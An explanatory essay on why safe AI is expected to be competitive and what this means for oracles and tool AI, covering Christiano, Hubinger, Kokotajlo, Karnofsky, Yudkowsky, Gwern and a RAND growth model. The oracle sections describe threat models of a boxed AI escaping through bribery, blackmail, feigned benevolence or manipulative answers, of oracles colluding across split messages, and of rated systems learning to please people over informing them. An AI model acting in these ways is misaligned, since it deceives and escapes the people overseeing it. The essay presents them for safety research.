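# How the demand for competitive AI safety shaped research on non-agentic AI

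## What it means for safe AI to be competitive

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than those people. Most of the methods that alignment researchers have proposed put a developer at a disadvantage, because they may take more time or computing power, or make the system perform worse. Some rivals will not wait. If their systems come out earlier or perform better, companies and governments will use those instead, and the safer design will make little difference.

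Many researchers have concluded from this that a safety technique deserves effort only if a system that uses it performs about as well, and costs about as much, as a system that does not. This competitiveness requirement matters especially for proposals to build powerful AI that predicts, explains or answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. Proponents think such AI would be much safer than AI that acts on its own. Critics reply that it would also be much less useful, and that somebody will build agentic AI anyway.

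### Agents and non-agentic systems

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps. A non-agentic system predicts, explains or answers without pursuing goals in the world. A self-driving car and a route planner show the difference. Both have a map and receive a destination. The route planner displays a route and an estimated time of arrival. The driver may ignore the route, and the software does nothing to prevent this. The self-driving car steers and brakes until it reaches the destination, taking another street if a lorry blocks its way.

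People want a self-driving car because it can get around obstacles, but the same ability is worrying in much more capable agents. If an agent is very good at reaching its goal and the goal is slightly wrong, a person who tries to stop or correct it becomes another obstacle. A route planner has no goal for anyone to obstruct. It can still do harm by sending a driver onto a closed road because its map is old, or by jamming a lane with ten thousand drivers, but each driver decides whether to follow the route.

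Relying on a person to act on a non-agentic system's output is also expensive. A taxi firm that uses route planners has to pay drivers, who need rest, and a firm with driverless cars does not. Turning the first product into the second doesn't take much engineering. If someone connects the planner's output to the steering and has it recompute the route as the car moves, the combination is an agent. A developer with a very good non-agentic system may therefore need little extra work to build an agent, and so may a less careful competitor with a similar system.

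### Christiano's requirement

In February 2017, Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the requirement in detail in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017). He wrote that a solution should be secure, meaning it works acceptably even when an adversary controls the system's surroundings; scalable, meaning it keeps working as the underlying learning methods improve; and competitive. He noted that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system, for example by building a spreadsheet instead, so competitiveness depends on how much a developer has to give up for safety.

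Christiano's essay describes an ideal in which safe AI is as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Alignment would not require extra engineering for each new field of use, or much more data or computation, and it would not force developers to use particular techniques or restrict their choices in other ways. The last condition is a problem for non-agentic AI, because a rule against building agents restricts what developers may build. A non-agentic design therefore falls short of the ideal unless agents turn out to have no advantage.

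Christiano also gave a more exact test, in which an alignment strategy succeeds if the additional resources it needs grow sublinearly. If *R* is all the resources that go into an AI system and *A*(*R*) is the part that goes to alignment, including both research and the extra resources needed to run the system, the strategy passes if the share *A*(*R*)/*R* falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Assuming *R* roughly tracks power, an overhead equal to the square root of *R* passes, while one that always takes 20 percent fails.

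| Total resources | Square-root overhead | As a share | 20 percent overhead | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 20% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 20,000,000 | 20% |

The square-root overhead passes because a developer at the bottom of the table would hardly notice it, even though it keeps growing in absolute terms. The 20 percent overhead fails because the developer gives up the same share at every scale.

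Because the test concerns only the long run, it rejects some small overheads and accepts some large ones. A constant overhead of 1 percent fails, though few developers would refuse it for a system they could trust. An overhead of *R* divided by its base-10 logarithm passes, even though it takes a quarter of the budget at 10,000 units, an eighth at 100 million and a twelfth at a trillion. A sublinear overhead may therefore be ruinous in a year when two laboratories are closely matched. Christiano's ideal of safe AI that matches the best AI covers the short run better than the formula does.

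One of Christiano's two arguments for demanding full competitiveness is that researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to predict how far short an uncompetitive one will fall. If a proposal forbids developers some technique, it clearly may put them at a disadvantage, but nobody can say whether the disadvantage will be 5 percent or enough to lose them the whole market. Under that uncertainty, people tend to conclude that things will probably be all right, and they are often too optimistic. Demanding full competitiveness guards against this optimism. Christiano added that a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with those they cannot.

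The other argument is that a single developer can't help much by adopting an uncompetitive method, because by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments might prevent this by requiring enough investment in alignment or restricting what developers may deploy. Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less prudent one. He thought society would be able and willing to make some sacrifice for safety, but that a larger sacrifice would make it harder to coordinate, so researchers should make coordination as easy as they can.

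These two arguments support different conclusions. The one about rivals favours cheaper methods because every saving makes agreement easier, but it gives no reason to abandon a method that adds 20 percent to costs if the only alternatives add 30 percent or do not work. The strict form of the requirement, under which a clear cost is enough to reject a method, depends on the argument about judgement, which assumes that nobody can estimate the cost. That assumption was very plausible in 2017, when the systems under discussion did not exist. It is weaker for a method that a laboratory can build today and test against ordinary systems, although such a test provides little evidence about systems several generations later.

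Christiano wrote that the three requirements together would lead researchers to "substantially narrow our focus". The essay lists only a few approaches to each problem because, Christiano explained, most research programmes were very unlikely to meet the requirements. It lists three for reliability: searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the system on them, training many models and relying on an answer when they agree, and understanding a model's structure well enough to know how it will behave in new situations. Christiano attributed the third approach to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied alignment mainly through theory, and called the search for a secure, competitive and scalable solution of that kind almost, though not completely, hopeless.

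The essay similarly argues against lower ambitions. Christiano wrote that if researchers decided superhuman performance was inherently unsafe and settled for less, they would give up a great deal of value, and the arrangement would last only while everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back. This argument comes close to ruling out several of the non-agentic proposals regardless of how safe they are. A researcher who accepts the competitiveness requirement can reject such a proposal before anyone has tried to build it.

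Christiano treated all of this as open to debate, and invited readers to push back on the strong forms of the requirements rather than quietly accept milder ones. He told readers who found the requirements too demanding that he saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and that it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible. If there was an obstacle, he thought researchers should understand it in detail, because that knowledge would guide less ambitious work and help institutions prepare for a world without a fully satisfying solution.

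A commenter on the essay's January 2019 repost on the AI Alignment Forum objected that the requirements were very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for something known to be sufficient and to relax that aim only if he met a fundamental obstacle. The commenter replied that even if the requirements are impossible to satisfy, researchers may never find that out. They could spend years trying to build a system they can prove robust, without succeeding or learning why, when ordinary systems might have been robust enough in practice to avoid catastrophe.

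The commenter's example is about security, but it also applies to overhead. Researchers could spend a decade looking for a method with no overhead while nobody worked on one with moderate overhead that developers would have accepted. The commenter also claimed, with less confidence, that conceptual thinking seldom reveals fundamental obstacles, but conceded that it had been very important in a few cases. Christiano's fallback depends on that claim being false, because researchers who rarely learn that a goal is impossible will rarely have reason to relax it.

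### Kinds of competitiveness

A safe AI design may be competitive in some senses but not others. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, scored each proposal on two kinds of competitiveness and two measures of safety. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use its training method without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

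Hubinger's standard is milder than Christiano's because it takes a developer's lead into account. Suppose that the resources of the leading developers quadruple every year, and that one of them devotes a fifth of its resources to alignment. It then reaches any given level of capability about two months later than an equally rich rival that devotes nothing to alignment. A team with a six-month lead would stay ahead despite this delay, but a team with a two-week lead would fall behind. The delay stays at two months for as long as the growth continues, so a constant 20 percent overhead, which fails Christiano's test at every scale, may be acceptable for a developer that is far enough ahead.

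Hubinger also wanted safe systems to be competitive so that they could reduce the danger from everyone else's systems. Doing nothing is very safe, in the sense that it will never directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves that danger in place. A safe system might reduce it by showing other developers how to build safely, by helping with later alignment research, or by giving its owners an advantage so large that they could reduce the risk themselves. A system that was excellent at alignment research but useless for running a company would serve this purpose, even though it would score badly on the economic part of Hubinger's definition. Hubinger left three other ways to reduce the risk outside the paper's scope: a fundamentally different way of building AI, some other technology that gives its owners a decisive advantage without advanced AI, and a global agreement not to build advanced AI.

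Two months before Hubinger's paper, Kokotajlo (2020) had divided competitiveness differently in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, and cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run. It is date-competitive if developers can have it ready as early as its rivals, or not much later. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers part of cost-competitiveness and part of date-competitiveness, since a team can lose its lead by running out of money or time.

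Daniel Kokotajlo's post sketches three futures to show that the kind of competitiveness that matters depends on how events unfold. It does not claim that these futures are the most likely. In one of them, an AI system that passes a certain threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The outcome then depends almost entirely on when a system arrives, so a project loses if its system arrives 100 days later than a rival's, even if it is twice as capable and half the price.

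In another of Kokotajlo's futures, billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy across several decades. The designs with the best combination of performance and cost shape the future, and nobody wins by being first. Small differences have time to add up. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other, more careful one grows by 8 percent, the careful firm will be little more than half as large after thirty years. In the last future, a few powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and the side with the best strategy wins. Each faction wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about what they cost.

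The same safety method can do well in one of these futures and badly in another. One of Kokotajlo's examples is impact regularization, which modifies an AI system to avoid having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo judged it cheap and fairly quick to develop, and thought it might be competitive in the gradual economic takeover. It would do very badly among the scheming factions, because an adviser to a world leader has to have large effects to be useful. Kokotajlo called these judgements "hot takes", and they rest on no data, but they do show that a claim that a method is uncompetitive needs to specify what the competition is about.

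Kokotajlo also argued, more gloomily, that in any contest between aligned and unaligned systems, at least one unaligned system will gain an edge by taking unethical shortcuts that the aligned ones will not. A small edge matters only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. But a contest decided entirely by which system is ready first is also bad, because alignment takes time. Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for something between these two extremes.

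### Taxes and walls

Researchers usually discuss what developers give up to make AI safe as the "alignment tax". *Alignment tax*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. *Alignment Tax*, a version of the entry on the discussion site LessWrong, includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the performance, so the choice is between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI.

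The tax can also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that there are probably undiscovered safety techniques that will also improve a system's other abilities so much that even a purely greedy company will have to adopt them. Such a technique would meet every version of the competitiveness requirement, but the existence of some wouldn't show that a particular non-agentic design will be one of them.

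According to an EA Forum summary, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

Non-agentic AI has a place under both responses. It may be easier to align, in which case research on it could reduce the tax, and developers or governments might agree to bear whatever tax remains. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post that accompanies a talk, includes a diagram of the field. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, who was writing a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that some of the strategy and policy work in the diagram serves to improve the world's ability to pay such taxes. Technical researchers who insist on a tax near zero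 are in effect assuming that this policy work will achieve little.

A single percentage can hide the difference between a method that imposes a small tax at every level of capability and one that stops working above some level. Many methods can't realistically have a tax of zero, if only because waiting for a person to check a system's work makes it slower and more expensive. A small, steady tax may be tolerable. With the second kind of method, the tax is low for years and then jumps to 100 percent past a certain point, because an unsafe system can devise and carry out plans that the safe one cannot, however much time, money or computing power its developer adds.

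Some alignment researchers fear that well-known methods have a limit of this sort. One is iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants work together on questions too hard for either alone, and developers then train a new system to imitate the group. The new system can keep up with an unaligned rival only if the group can reproduce every kind of thinking the rival does, which it probably cannot. Another is transparency research, which tries to explain in human terms what happens inside an AI system. Even perfect tools can only give the best explanation that a human could understand. If powerful systems rely on concepts too complicated or alien for people to grasp, a developer who uses only what people understand will have a much weaker system.

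The fear that a safe method will limit what a system can do may be exaggerated. The concepts it can't handle may matter in some fields and hardly at all in others, and the method is still useful if the limit is high enough. Developers might need it only for systems slightly more capable than people, which could then take over the alignment research for their successors. But a limit on capability can't be handled like a 20 percent overhead, which a government can subsidise or require every developer to bear. No subsidy gets a system past the limit, so developers have to find a better method or agree not to pursue the capabilities beyond it.

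Researchers disagree about whether making AI non-agentic only makes it less competitive or prevents it from being competitive at all. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen argues for something close to the second view. Gillen used to think that a language model with a small amount of extra training would stay close to a simulator, a system that imitates the text it has seen, and would therefore probably be safe. Gillen now considers this a mistake that came from trying too hard to learn from the best systems of the time, and thinks useful superhuman capability involves goal-directedness, meaning that the algorithm has to model how different actions would lead to different results. If so, developers cannot remove the goal-directedness and keep the usefulness.

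The debatable step is from a model of consequences to a system that acts on that model. A route planner models where each turn leads, and a person does the driving. Route planning is easy, though, because people drew the map in advance and the driver typed in the destination. In scientific research or running a company, much of the work is deciding what to try next. It is far from clear how much of that work a system can leave to a person and still outperform a rival that does all of it itself.

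## Oracles and tool AI: systems that only answer questions

Two early proposals for non-agentic AI leave all action to people. An oracle only answers questions, while a tool AI gives information or plans, and humans decide whether to act on them. The finished systems might look much alike, but their proponents started from different assumptions. Researchers who worked on oracles assumed that a very capable system might have dangerous goals, and looked for restrictions that would make those goals harmless. The best-known proponent of tool AI thought developers could build a very capable system with no goals.

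### The boxed oracle

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The usual plan is to put such a system in a "box" by cutting it off from networks and machinery, leaving a single channel for its answers. Removing every other action makes the system safer but also less useful. A boxed oracle can design an experiment, but people have to run it, report the results and ask the next question. The paper concludes that an AI limited in this way might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

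Part of the danger of an oracle comes from its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a perfect box and pointed out that a clever enough system might still get out through bribery, blackmail, a show of benevolence, or answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release. Their deliberately pessimistic model assumes that the oracle chooses from a set of outputs, that at least one of them leads to its release, and that release earns the highest possible reward. An intelligent system that maximises reward will then choose such an output whatever the question. Nobody knows how easily an AI could manipulate people like this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for designs that would be safe even if it were easy.

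Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, lists further problems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even an oracle that worked as intended would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

### The counterfactual oracle

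A prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may give one whose wording makes it come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that helps them prevent what it describes.

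Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle deals with both manipulation and self-fulfilling predictions by rewarding the system only for answers that nobody reads. A user asks about something that will become known later, such as a company's share price in three months. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before the user reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" prevents anyone from ever seeing the answer, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the true value is known.

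If *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)² after an erasure and zero otherwise. Only accuracy after erasures affects the reward, so the oracle's best answer is the average value it expects *F* to take if nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricked a reader into releasing the system would get no reward, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader. This design depends on the automatic checker being impossible to manipulate.

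Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If investors read it, the company made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit, so publishing a prediction of 6 for a company that would have made 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned what would happen without publication.

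For that company, the only published prediction that would have come true is 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for being right in public could therefore learn to answer 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75 percent. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 also moves the market, but its training does not favour answers for having that effect. The drawback for its users is that 6 is wrong for the actual world, where the prediction is published.

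The design has other drawbacks too. Questions must be precise enough for a machine to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the prediction. Users also can't get around an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The system also learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the developer loses an answer that somebody wanted, while a rival that learns from every answer still gets a hundred times as much feedback.

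*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) later clarified the design by representing it as two linked worlds, the real one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the world where the answer goes unread, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users need not lose any. But the answers still describe a world in which nobody has read them, which is fine for a warning about a flood or a bank failure but much less helpful when the user wants to know what will happen if they take the oracle's advice.

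### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a short list of possible answers. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, and it is hard to see how either word could get it released. A developer who wants more varied answers can estimate how long the shortest dangerous message would be and allow only shorter ones. The safety comes from letting out very little information, but this also makes the system less useful, because a firm can't get a drug design, a contract or a computer program from a system that picks its answers from a list.

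The design suits questions such as which of twenty companies' shares will do best next week. The reward can fall in equal steps from 1 for picking the best performer to 0 for picking the worst. Each reward must depend on a single answer, because a system rewarded over a long series could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Because people read the answers, predictions can again become self-fulfilling. The problem is worst when naming an unlikely option makes it likely, as when investors rush to buy the share the oracle has picked.

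Some questions have no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. Someone who asks an oracle which research project to fund, and then funds it, won't know how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, but the method requires the user to pay for a second project each time.

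Combining several oracles to get a longer answer is risky. Suppose a developer trusts messages of up to 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 options, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. This is safe if people can verify the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if the message led to their release. Long answers are therefore safe only for problems that split into small parts that people can check one by one, which takes time.

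### Karnofsky's tool AI

The comparison between a route planner and an agent draws heavily on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it to explain why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give a superhuman AI goals in harmony with what people want, which it called "Friendliness theory". One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

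According to Karnofsky, an agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, as Google Maps displays a route. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and Karnofsky expected this to remain true of very advanced AI. He understood an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. A tool would need no box, because it would have no overall goal and so no reason to trick anyone. It might still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first.

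A tool's safety comes from leaving out the step that executes the action and from keeping the data fixed, so the tool can't gather the information it needs on its own. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that developers could let it skip human review for kinds of data collection that had proved safe. Each of these exemptions would save time but make the tool a little more like an agent.

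Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply Friendliness theory, since it would slow the project down just as ordinary caution would. He thought the appropriate response was to adopt security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Christiano, writing five years later, also worried about careless rivals but concluded that researchers should make safety methods that put developers at little competitive disadvantage. This difference matters for the later debate because Karnofsky's answer works only if somebody can enforce it.

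### Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool that plans better than people would need most of the same parts as an agent: a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, and ways to search for plans and explain them. Each part could go wrong, so making the tool safe would take the same specialists as making an agent safe. Because the search could never cover every possible plan, the choice of algorithm would affect which plans it found.

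Yudkowsky thought that getting a tool to explain its plans was especially tricky. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction. Developers could ask for plans that people understand, but then the system has to choose between explanations by predicting how the user will react to each one. If it scores explanations by how well things turn out, it may tell the user something false that leads to a result it rates highly. If it scores them by the user's happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

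Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, avoids this problem because it displays a route without modelling how the driver will feel about it. The two disagree, in effect, about whether a superhuman plan can be useful without an explanation chosen for its effect on the reader. Chatbot developers have since run into a mild version of the problem. They train their systems on people's ratings, and Gwern notes that raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers. A system that only answers questions can therefore still learn to please people rather than inform them.

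The reply also disputes Karnofsky's view that software naturally takes the form of suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them, but most programs don't consult anyone, because getting human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little. These are all narrow systems, so they are little evidence about whether a general agent would be safe, but they do suggest that buyers would want one.

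Despite his work on oracles, Armstrong added another objection in the short post *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, and could be a side effect of something more complicated. The plan could also be for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

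A commenter objected that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that an instruction to do one thing and stop rules out creating an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, even if the plan is to create an agent. He is right, but a person still has to carry out the plan, so his argument works only if the user is either deceived or willing. A competitive market would probably have plenty of willing users, since the plan is good by their own standards.

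### Gwern's case for agents

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued mainly about safety. In an essay that predates the language model GPT-3, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safe. The essay contains two separate arguments, one about acting and one about learning.

The argument about acting is that customers want results more than advice. They would rather reach their destination than have good directions, and would rather have a trading profit than excellent advice on which share to buy. An agent delivers the result, while a tool leaves part of the work to a person, who limits the speed of the whole process. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, for example, better software can't make trading more than twice as fast.

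The limit matters more as AI improves. If an AI system needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check it, removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, including 60 for the check. Removing the person now makes the process about twelve times faster. At that point a firm might accept an AI that is worse in other respects if it can work unsupervised.

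Human input may also stop improving the results. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves that the programs suggested, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist. Some firms or armies will give in, and others will then have to compete with them. Gwern therefore expects agents to win unless they are considerably worse than tools.

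The argument about learning goes further, because it implies that agents will also give better answers. It begins with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can imitate any tool by choosing only to answer, and it can do better where actions help. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

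To show that the advantage is large, Gwern describes many ways in which a system can learn more by choosing. It can decide which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard problem and which examples to learn from. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed, as when a learner is looking for the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". Finding that point to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand random examples, but only about ten if the learner can pick the midpoint of the remaining interval each time.

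The last kind of choice is to act and see what happens. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by then playing against itself and reaching positions that the collection did not contain. Learning from a fixed collection leaves gaps wherever people avoid obvious mistakes, so a tool may be safe in the sense that it is not an agent and still fail badly as soon as something unusual happens. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

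### Where the argument is weaker

The argument about acting is stronger than the argument about learning. Much of the evidence about learning concerns choices about a system's own training and computation, and a system that picks its own training examples or spends longer on hard questions need not pursue any goal in the world. Developers could use nearly all of these methods to build a better oracle. Even AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game, and a program trained that way can show a human player the best move. Only experiments in the real world clearly require the kind of agency that worried Karnofsky. The proof compares the best possible systems and doesn't account for their cost or safety.

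One of Gwern's examples shows that a product that only displays suggestions may be less of a tool than it looks. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to take account of a recommendation's later effects. One of the method's lead authors called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because it could lead users towards "a different state". The user still decides what to click on, but the developers are rewarding the system for changing the user, which is the incentive that the counterfactual oracle removes.

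The computer scientist Boaz Barak has answered Gwern on different grounds. Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and does not insist on keeping humans in every decision. But Barak thinks tools and agents specialise. In this view, prediction on a fixed set of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence, so very large predictive models will supply most of the intelligence and agents will be built on top of them. Barak compares the predictive model to a forklift, with a light adapter for each particular job. By this account, 99.9 percent of the computation for the chatbot model GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict the next piece of text.

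This is a good reply to the claim that tools must be less intelligent. The chatbots of the early 2020s knew a great deal about almost everything and mostly just answered questions, which fits Barak's picture better than Gwern's. The proportion is out of date, because developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since GPT-3.5. The forklift is also only partly reassuring for anyone who hopes the world will stay with tools, because an adapter that needs little computation may be enough to turn one into an agent.

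### RAND's two economies

The argument so far covers the direction of competitive pressure but not its strength. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy would gain from agents. Sytsma compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. The comparison used an endogenous growth model, in which research produces the ideas that raise productivity. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing new values for the uncertain quantities, such as how much computing hardware an agent needs.

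| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, agents add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. The report's main results put Agent World's GDP in 2045 at about 3.6 times that of Tool World, although other passages give three times and nearly four times. A few runs in which Agent World becomes vastly richer raise all of these averages considerably. With the median gap of 2.6 points, its economy would be only about 65 percent larger after twenty years. Tool World comes out slightly ahead in about 2 percent of runs, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

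The size of the gap follows largely from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 percent more productive, and it helps the rest of the economy only through the resulting ideas. Total research effort therefore always stays below twice what the human researchers would manage alone. In Agent World, each agent does the work of between one and ten people in ordinary production, and the number of agents grows with investment in computing. Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising for this reason. Tools that made office workers or builders much more productive would narrow the gap, but the model does not include them.

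The model also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that agents do what people want. Its estimate is thus an upper bound on the benefits, and it cannot show whether agents are worth the risk. The model also leaves out rival firms and countries. It compares an economy with agents to one without them, so it roughly measures what everyone would give up under an agreement to build only tools. The simulations do not cover a single firm that gives up agents while its competitors keep them. Such a firm could lose far more, relative to its size, or could do quite well in a niche where customers want advice.

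The result is less discouraging for tools than the headline suggests if it is read as an estimate of the cost of an agreement. Sytsma calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for its slower growth until 2045, depending on risk aversion. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma describes the lower figure as a fairly modest threshold when the danger is human extinction. But the report also estimates that reaching self-replicating agents one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, which gives anyone who expects a good share of that a reason to hurry.

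### Agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the leading laboratories were openly trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their announcements. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to AI agents, xAI promoted its Grok 3 model in similar terms, and Google announced agents that could watch a user do a task once and learn to plan similar ones. Like Gwern, the supplement says companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this.

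The products arrived later than the announcements. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professionals'. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent when run at high effort. Anthropic's table lists about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

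Gwern's prediction allowed for agents to lose while they were considerably worse, and at 2.5 percent they certainly were. For most of these projects in 2025, a client would have done much better to hire a freelancer who used AI as a tool. But the figure rose to 41.3 percent within thirteen months, so that can change quickly. The index does not compare agents with people who have good tools, and such people might still do better on many of the projects where agents fail. It also leaves out the work of checking which results are good, which somebody has to do while agents fail more often than they succeed.

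The prediction about the market has held up well, after a delay. The prediction that tools would be less intelligent than agents is harder to judge, because the agents of 2026 grew out of predictive models, as Barak expected, and then improved through training on tasks, as Gwern expected. Hardly anyone has tested how good a pure question-answering system could be with the same budget.

### Uses for an oracle that loses the market

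Research on oracles may still have been useful. Customers choose agents because agents do more for them, and the price barely reflects the risk to everyone else. Their choice is good evidence that a company selling only oracles would struggle, but poor evidence about whether an oracle would be worth having for a few important jobs. Karnofsky hoped that a tool could help work out how to make agents safe, which is also one of the ways Hubinger thought a safe system might reduce the danger from others.

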